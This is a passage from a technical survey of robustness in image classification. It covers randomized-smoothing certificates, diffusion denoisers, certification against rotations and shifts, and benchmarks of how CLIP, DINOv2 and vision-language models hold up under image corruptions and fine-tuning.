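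The proof uses the base classifier that would help the attacker most. Among classifiers that answer A on a share p_A of the first cloud, this one answers A least often on the second. Its wrong answers therefore belong at points that are rare in the first cloud but common in the second. How common a point is in the second cloud relative to the first depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore answers A on the half-space before a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and gives wrong answers everywhere beyond it.

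This boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the attacker's move, the probability of A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example with p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of size 0.3 can lower the probability of A to 87%, one of size 0.5 to 63%, and one of size 0.58 to 50%, where another class can be equally likely. These are the lowest probabilities possible for any base classifier with the same p_A.

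The radius equals the distance that the flat-boundary formula gives for an error rate of 1 − p_A. A half-space is also the extreme case of the isoperimetric inequality discussed earlier. Unlike the formula, the theorem assumes nothing about curvature, because it concerns the vote rather than the network's answer on a single picture.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius, whatever the method. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its answers, and R equals the distance from the input to its decision boundary.

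### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common class. They then classify 100,000 new copies, count how often that class comes up, and calculate a lower bound on p_A from the count. The second set has to be new because the class was chosen for being the most common in the first set, so its share there would overstate p_A.

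If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound is about 0.99 and the radius is 0.58. If 991 of 1,000 copies do, the share is the same, but the bound drops to about 0.98 and the radius to 0.50.

For any given picture, the bound allows at most a 0.1% chance that the noise draws produce too large a radius. An attacker who doesn't know the noise in advance cannot raise this chance by choosing a cleverer perturbation.

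Sampling also limits the radius. If all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which is still below 1. The largest possible radius grows very slowly with n:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation pictures at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Classifying a picture without calculating its radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

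### Why the base classifier has to handle noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it guarantees little if that classifier does badly on noisy images. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves an ImageNet picture a distance of about 97, far from anything in an ordinary training set. A classifier trained only on such a set may give many different answers for noisy copies of the same picture, which makes the radius small. It may also give the same wrong answer every time, in which case the guarantee is worthless because it applies to a wrong answer.

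*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for CIFAR-10 with and without noise training. They use noise from a Laplace distribution and limit the L1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. At an L1 size of 0.5, one early method guaranteed correct answers on 10.6% of pictures without noise training, about the rate of guessing, and on 55.7% with it. (The paper's own method reports 84.3%, but it replaces the network with a linear approximation near each picture, so its guarantee seems to depend on how good that approximation is.)

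*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise, instead of training the classifier on noise. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as the base classifier. This method can use an existing classifier without retraining it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to recover a picture x from mixtures of the form

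$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is noise of strength 1 and α_t shrinks as the step number t grows. The software looks for the step at which the ratio of noise to picture matches the smoothing noise, which requires (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ². These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1. The matching step has α_t = 0.5, and the software multiplies the noisy picture by 0.71 before denoising it.

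A diffusion model normally removes noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in a single step. They suggest that the later steps only destroy information, since each adds new noise. A single step also takes hundreds of times less computation, which matters when thousands of copies of each picture have to be denoised.

Denoised images still differ from the clean ones the classifier learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves the results by training the classifier to handle this difference. Carlini and colleagues also found that further training on CIFAR-10 raised guaranteed accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%.

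### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least r. These are results for ImageNet, using the best of several noise strengths at each radius. DRT trains its own networks for smoothing:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
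| DRT, 2021 | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion denoiser helped most at small radii, while DRT was clearly better at 3.0. Their differences at 1.5 and 2.0 are too small to be reliable, since Carlini and colleagues tested only 1,000 pictures. Their classifier was also much stronger than the one from 2019, with 88.6% accuracy on clean pictures before smoothing, so the denoiser explains only part of the improvement.

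The choice of σ involves a trade-off. In the 2019 results, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. But with 100,000 copies, σ = 0.25 cannot guarantee a radius above 0.95, and σ = 0.5 cannot go beyond 1.91. (Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 as the best setting for a radius of 2.0, which must be a slip. The comparison by Carlini and colleagues pairs the same 19% with the clean accuracy for σ = 1.)

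In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level σ separately for each image. An attacker might then try to change the choice of σ, so a second smoothed classifier makes that choice and certifies it too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two certificates' chances of error add up. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report accuracy improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are apparently relative improvements, not percentage points.

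The margin bound described earlier can also guarantee an answer, without any noise, if the score gap is large and the network's Lipschitz constant L is small. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is 1,024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from operations with a constant of at most 1.

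That requirement rules out most convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. Their network therefore combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels. They scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters and reported gains of up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind on ImageNet at a radius of 1. The guarantee is exact and requires no sampling.

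Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack aren't directly comparable. The CIFAR-10 network that Wu and colleagues trained adversarially kept 86.1% accuracy under attacks of L2 size 0.5, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 65.5%. But 86.1% is an upper limit on the first network's worst-case accuracy, and 65.5% is a lower limit on the smoothed classifier's (apart from the small sampling error), so the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which is more robust.

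### What the guarantee leaves out

An L2 guarantee covers only tiny changes when an attacker may alter every pixel value. Changing each of d values by r gives an L2 size of r√d, so a radius of R covers changes of up to R/√d per value. For an ImageNet picture and R = 0.5, that limit is a third of a grey level. Covering the usual test limit of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1.

*GSmooth* (2022) cites two analyses from 2020, one of which compared many noise distributions, that found smoothing poorly suited to L∞ limits in high dimensions. The problem is less severe than it looks if the extra dimensions come only from higher resolution because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger pictures tolerate stronger noise. Doubling a picture's width and height doubles √d, but averaging each 2 by 2 block halves the noise, so σ and R can double too. By this reasoning, the protection per pixel value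 stays about the same.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each picture. A system that runs the certified network just once per picture has no guarantee. Voting systems can use only a limited number of copies, and they give no answer when the vote is too close. In the 2019 ImageNet tests, this happened for 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it happen much more often by finding a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the top class with barely more than half the votes.

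A guaranteed answer can be wrong, because the theorem guarantees only that the answer will not change. Certified accuracy counts only the guaranteed answers that are correct, but identifying them requires known labels, which a system in use doesn't have. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

### Guarantees for rotations and shifts

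A small rotation can have a very large L2 size, so Gaussian noise on the pixels gives no useful direct guarantee against it. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds the noise to the angle instead. The software rotates each copy of the image by a random angle and takes a vote, as in the method described earlier. If two rotations in a row gave exactly the same image as one rotation by the total angle, the theorem would apply unchanged, with R in degrees. With σ = 30° and 84% of the votes for one class, the answer would then stay the same for rotations of up to about 30°.

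But interpolation prevents rotations from combining perfectly. Rotating a picture by 15° twice blurs it twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30°. A rotation certificate for a received picture also may not cover the original, because rotating a tilted picture back does not restore its original pixels. An L2 ball around a perturbed picture does contain the original if the radius is larger than the perturbation.

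Fischer and colleagues treat the difference as a pixel perturbation and find an upper bound E on its L2 size. They then smooth twice, with an outer vote over random rotations and an inner vote over Gaussian noise for each rotation. The inner vote guarantees that a difference of up to E cannot change its result. Their most thorough CIFAR-10 test used 200 rotations with 15,000 noisy copies each, or 3 million classifier runs per picture.

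With this method, they certified rotations of up to 30° for 50% of pictures from a ten-class version of ImageNet, but only 6% with all 1,000 classes and the same settings. Finding the largest possible E for big photographs took too much computation, so for both figures they used the largest value among ten random angles. The certificates therefore formally hold only against randomly chosen rotations, not against rotations chosen by an attacker. On MNIST, where they could compute a sound bound from the received picture alone, they certified that 81% of digits rotated by up to 10° got the same answer as the original.

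*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes transformations that combine exactly, so that applying two in a row equals applying a single one of the same kind, from those that don't. Shifts by whole pixels combine exactly if a mirror image fills the empty border. Gaussian blurs do too, because their squared widths add up, so a blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5. For such transformations, the software can take a vote among the classifier's predictions at random settings without correcting for interpolation.

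For rotation and rescaling, the method returns to Gaussian noise on the pixels. As the angle changes, the picture traces a curve through pixel space. The software rotates the picture to many closely spaced angles and calculates a guaranteed radius around each result. If all these rotated pictures get the same answer, and every point on the curve is within the smallest radius of one of them, then no angle in the range can change the answer. To check the points in between, the software calculates how fast the pixel values can change with the angle. For CIFAR-10, it used 556 angles, and this check took less than two seconds per picture.

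The table compares the certified accuracy with accuracy under attacks adapted to each classifier:

| Allowed transformation | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shift up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | 86.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rescaling up to 30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
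| ImageNet, shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet, rescaling up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing provided a guarantee and improved accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, it also provided a guarantee, but the smoothed classifier was no more accurate than an ordinary network against known rotation attacks and less accurate against known rescaling attacks, probably because the pixel noise lowers its accuracy on every image.

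A guarantee against whole-pixel shifts doesn't require smoothing, because a program can try all of the roughly 31,000 shifts of up to 100 pixels. This also works with black borders. An existing method of this kind certified 43.2% of the ImageNet pictures.

Li and colleagues also certified some combinations of perturbations. For a rotation of up to 30° together with a brightness change of up to 20% and a pixel perturbation of L2 size up to 0.05, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 26.6%. None of their combinations includes skew, and none includes both rotation and shift, which Engstrom and colleagues combined in their attacks.

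## Do large pretrained models still need this training?

Training on a very large image collection replaces part of what augmentation does for smaller networks. A large pretrained model loses only a few percentage points of accuracy under mild noise, fog or compression, even without deliberate training on them. Strong noise and blur still cause many errors. Fine-tuning the model on one distortion removes a good share of the errors it causes, but may not help with other distortions.

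The tests in this section use random or fixed perturbations, so they don't measure protection against an attacker. Even the best ImageNet network pretrained on web pictures needed adversarial training to resist attacks.

### CLIP on corrupted pictures

CLIP can classify pictures without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, does the same for a short description of each category, and chooses the category whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

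Severe corruption greatly lowers CLIP's accuracy. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that a mid-sized CLIP transformer, ViT-B/16, scores 67.7% on clean ImageNet, but that its mean accuracy on ImageNet-C is as low as 24.5% at severity 5. Most corruptions caused a noticeable drop even at severity 1. A larger network helps. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) lists an average accuracy of 32.0% for ViT-B/16 and 44.6% for the larger ViT-L/14. Accuracy also varied with the type of corruption, and ViT-B/16 scored 45.4% under frost but only 13.5% under frosted-glass blur.

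How robust a model looks also depends on the number of categories it has to distinguish. In *SWORDBENCH* (2026), Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues put a small trained classifier on top of CLIP ViT-L/14 and used only ten dissimilar ImageNet categories, such as "tractor", "goldfish" and "pizza". Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy only from severity 3 and shot noise only from severity 4, with the largest losses at severity 5. Of the 19 corruptions, only these two consistently lowered accuracy for CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on pictures and captions. Distinguishing a tractor from a goldfish takes less detail than distinguishing two breeds of terrier, so these ten categories probably make CLIP look more robust than all 1,000 would.

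### Mild perturbations

Many everyday changes to pictures are weaker than those in ImageNet-C. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models used as starting points for other tasks, applying nine perturbations at five evenly spaced settings each. Four of the models were CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and two were DINOv2 models, trained on 142 million unlabelled ones.

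For classification, they used CLIP ViT-L/14 without further training and the largest DINOv2 model with a one-layer classifier trained on its embeddings. The table gives clean accuracy in the first row and the average loss in percentage points below it. Food101 contains photographs of 101 dishes:

| | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
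| Frosted-glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Defocus blur, radius 1 to 5 pixels | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Local stretching | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 to 70 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.02 to 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Changed brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Reduced contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

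DINOv2 lost an average of 1.9 points on ImageNet and 4.8 on Food101, although its clean accuracy was higher on Food101. Robustness therefore depends on the task as well as the model. These losses are much smaller than CLIP's on ImageNet-C, partly because the perturbations here are milder. Only the strongest of the five noise settings exceeds ImageNet-C's severity 1.

### How much comes from higher clean accuracy?

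DINOv2's higher accuracy on clean images seems to explain about a third of its advantage over an older supervised network under Gaussian noise. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested misclassifies about half of ImageNet's test images at σ = 0.10. DINOv2 lost an average of 0.9 points over five settings, or 4.5 points in total. Even if the whole loss occurred at σ = 0.10, its accuracy would be about 82%. That is 32 points above ResNet-50's, compared with a gap of 10.5 points on clean images.

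CLIP's advantage can't come from clean accuracy. It scores 7.7 points below ResNet-50 on clean pictures, but by the same reasoning it keeps at least 56% accuracy at σ = 0.10.

Model size, as well as the size of the training collection, could account for the rest. The DINOv2 model has more than a billion parameters. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a mid-sized transformer coped far better with strong noise than a much smaller one, although both were pretrained on extra data.

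Architecture may contribute too. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), a transformer scored 71.2% on clean images and 47.7% on ImageNet-C, while ResNet-50 scored 76.1% and 39.2%. The transformer therefore kept 67% of its clean accuracy, compared with 52% for ResNet-50. But the transformer's average includes the benchmark's four extra corruptions, which may be easier. Its low clean accuracy also suggests that it was trained on ImageNet alone, in which case large-scale pretraining didn't produce the advantage. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) also found a transformer clearly more robust than BiT, a large convolutional network, though the transformer did particularly badly when the contrast was changed.

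One CLIP model can make fewer errors than another on corrupted pictures and still lose more accuracy to corruption. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares versions that OpenAI trained on the same data. On one test set, the version for 336-pixel pictures had a mean corruption error 15% lower than the standard version's, but its relative error, which subtracts errors on clean pictures, was 64% higher. On another test set, the 336-pixel version was better on both measures.

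### How far the embeddings move

Liu and colleagues also measured robustness without using labels, by checking how much a picture's embedding changes. They scale every embedding to length 1, so that all of them lie on a sphere, and compare the embeddings of differently perturbed copies of one picture. Their first score uses the smallest cosine of the angle between any two copies:

$$R_{\cos}=\frac{1-\min_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)}{2}$$

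Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the embeddings, including the original picture's. A score of 0 means the perturbation doesn't change the embedding. A second score, half of the largest distance between two embeddings, is always the square root of the first, so it adds no information.

The third score, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. Suppose three copies have embeddings in one plane, each 120° from the other two. The smallest cosine is −0.5, so the first score is 0.75, while DivergenceRadius is 1, its largest possible value. Liu and colleagues prefer the DivergenceRadius result because the three embeddings sum to zero.

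In practice the radii were far smaller. For CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, the average radius was 0.084 under JPEG compression and 0.108 under defocus blur. Any two embeddings inside a ball of radius 0.108 have a cosine similarity of at least 0.977. Liu and colleagues call the models generally non-robust, but whether a movement of this size matters depends on how close the embeddings of different categories are. Corruption may also bring the categories closer together. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, cites earlier evidence that CLIP's embeddings vary less, both within and between categories, as corruption becomes more severe.

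For a given model and dataset, perturbations with a larger average radius also reduced accuracy more, with a correlation between 0.89 and 0.94 across the nine perturbations. The radius is less useful for comparing models. Liu and colleagues found larger radii for CLIP ViT-L/14 than for ViT-B/16 under every perturbation, yet the larger network is more accurate on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. Transformers had smaller radii than convolutional CLIP networks of similar size in every test. DINOv2's radius of 0.038 under JPEG compression was smaller than CLIP's, but its radius of 0.146 under defocus blur was larger.

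### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models use a pretrained image network to answer written questions rather than choose among fixed categories. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine such models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They applied 42 perturbations at three strengths each, and seven that have no adjustable strength, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings.

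The multiple-choice questions came from two benchmarks. MMBench mostly tests whether a model can recognize what a picture shows, while MMMU-Pro requires specialist reasoning. Removing the pictures lowered average accuracy on MMBench by 46.7 points, from about 88%, but lowered it on MMMU-Pro by only 11.9 points. A model that can often answer without the picture has less accuracy to lose when the picture is damaged.

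Most perturbations did little harm. On MMBench, each model lost between 1.7 and 3.5 points on average over all the settings, and losses above 10 points occurred in only 58 of 1,197 combinations of model and setting. These are losses in percentage points for two of the families, at low, medium and high strength:

| Perturbation, MMBench | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsampling") | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
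| Local stretching | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

Upsampling caused the largest loss, 33.9 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute such losses to interpolation, and suggest that resampling and stretching disturb the patches into which a transformer divides the picture, but they didn't test this explanation. Missing content could explain much of the loss. Enlarging a picture doesn't by itself remove content, but if the program then cropped it to its original size, the strongest setting, a factor of 6, would leave only 1/36 of the area. The published settings include only the enlargement factor, so they don't show whether the pictures were cropped.

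Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "spatially fragile", but some spatial changes harm them less than others. Rotation by 30° and skew by 25° were not among the five most harmful strong perturbations for any model on MMBench. For the largest Qwen model, the fifth-largest loss was 5.7 points, so neither rotation nor skew can have lowered its score by more than that.

Some perturbations also change the correct answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. Mirroring swaps left and right and makes text hard to read, while inverting colours can change the answers to questions about colour. The benchmark keeps the original answers, so it may count some correct answers as errors.

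Bigger models weren't reliably more robust. Erol compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a 500-million-parameter one on mildly blurred pictures, and both lost 3 points, but the test used only 100 pictures, too few to show whether size matters. Extra reasoning before answering didn't prevent the worst failures, since two Qwen models built to do this still lost about 30 points under the strongest upsampling.

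### Why severity predicted difficulty poorly

Averaged over the nine models, mild frosted-glass blur cost 8.1 points on MMBench, while darkening pictures to a tenth of their brightness cost 1.6. (A separate table gives 4.0 points for darkening in the Qwen family, which is hard to reconcile with 1.6, but is still below that family's 7.0 for mild glass blur.)

People notice darkening immediately, but like reduced contrast, it can be almost fully reversed, in this case by multiplying the pixel values by ten. Glass blur moves pixels at random, so no such formula can restore them. "Low" and "high" therefore rank strengths only within one perturbation, not across different ones.

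For glass blur, the "low" and "high" labels may even be in the wrong order. Glass blur usually smooths the picture, swaps nearby pixels at random, and smooths it again. VLM-RobustBench changes only the amount of smoothing between settings. At the low setting, the swapped pixels stay sharp, like fine noise, while the stronger smoothing at the high setting averages them with their neighbours. This probably explains why accuracy was higher at the high setting.

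For most other perturbations, greater strength did predict larger losses on MMBench. Losses above 10 points occurred in 2 of 378 cases at low strength, 9 at medium and 38 at high. The average rank correlation between strength and loss was 0.71. On MMMU-Pro the correlation was only 0.34, and in 56% of cases the losses at the three strengths were out of order.

Saxena and colleagues say these reversals reflect true model behaviour because the perturbations are the same in every run. But the choice of questions also introduces chance, and they used only 532 from MMMU-Pro. If a perturbation had no real effect, the three measured losses would fall in random order and, ignoring ties, break the expected ranking five times out of six. Many of the reversals could therefore come from perturbations that make almost no difference.

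### What fine-tuning still adds

A pretrained model can still improve a lot on a distortion it handles badly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took a transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 pictures with either blur or Gaussian noise. They call this adversarial, but it is ordinary augmentation, with no search for harmful perturbations. Accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to 72.5% after training on the mildest blur and to 75.3% after training on the strongest.

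Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but training on blur didn't help with noise, or vice versa. Rusak and colleagues had found wider benefits from noise training, so the lack of transfer may depend on the noise strength, the network or the small number of training images.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP without labels, using 20,000 ImageNet pictures and JPEG-compressed copies of them. If f is the original network, f′ the new one, and x̃ the compressed copy of x, they minimise the average of

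$$-\cos\big(f'(x),f'(\tilde x)\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f(x),f'(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the embeddings of the clean and compressed pictures together. The second keeps the new embeddings of clean pictures close to the old ones. With λ = 0, the average radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy was 0.16%, close to guessing among 1,000 categories. With λ = 1, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.06, and clean accuracy fell from 68.4% to 68.0%.

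Fine-tuning can make CLIP's embeddings steadier with little loss of clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues report the radius and clean accuracy after fine-tuning, but not accuracy on compressed pictures, so the practical benefit is uncertain. Before fine-tuning, compression lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points.

Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, used a similar idea for much stronger distortions. They made two copies of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and processes clean pictures. The other, the student, processes distorted versions and learns to match the teacher's embedding of the whole picture, its features for each patch, and its attention maps, which record how much weight the network gives to each patch. This step needs no labels. They then fine-tuned the student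 on labelled distorted pictures and compared it with a copy of DINO that had only the labelled fine-tuning:

| Distortion, 100 ImageNet categories | Fine-tuning only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Gaussian blur, width 5 pixels | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Gaussian blur, width 9 pixels | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| 75% of pixels removed | 82.9% | 85.4% |
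| 90% of pixels removed | 78.3% | 81.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning already reached 82.6% accuracy under the stronger noise. Matching the clean features added about 1 to 4 points. Most of the gain under noise came from matching the whole-picture embedding, which alone gave 84.1% at σ = 0.5. The student also trained for 25 more passes through the distorted pictures, which may account for some of its advantage.

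The advantage was larger on small datasets. On STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, accuracy with 90% of pixels removed rose from 69.5% to 91.0%. The student had already processed distorted versions of about 130,000 ImageNet images, far more than the comparison network had processed.

Each student handles only one kind of distortion, so this method requires knowing the distortion in advance. Test-time adaptation avoids this requirement by using the unlabelled pictures the network receives to adjust it while it is in use. *Semantic Anchor Transport* raised CLIP's average accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100 from 32.0% to 51.2% for ViT-B/16 and from 44.6% to 69.5% for ViT-L/14. But adaptation can also reduce accuracy, as when an older method, TENT, lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy under frosted-glass blur from 13.5% to 4.8%.

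A model pretrained on a large collection of images doesn't always beat a small network trained for the task, even after adaptation. *Mint* (2025) adapts CLIP's ViT-B/32 to one picture at a time and reaches an average accuracy of 70.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, without training it on noise, and it scored 74.5%. Unlike CLIP, that network learned from labelled examples of the ten categories and from pictures of the same small size as the test images.
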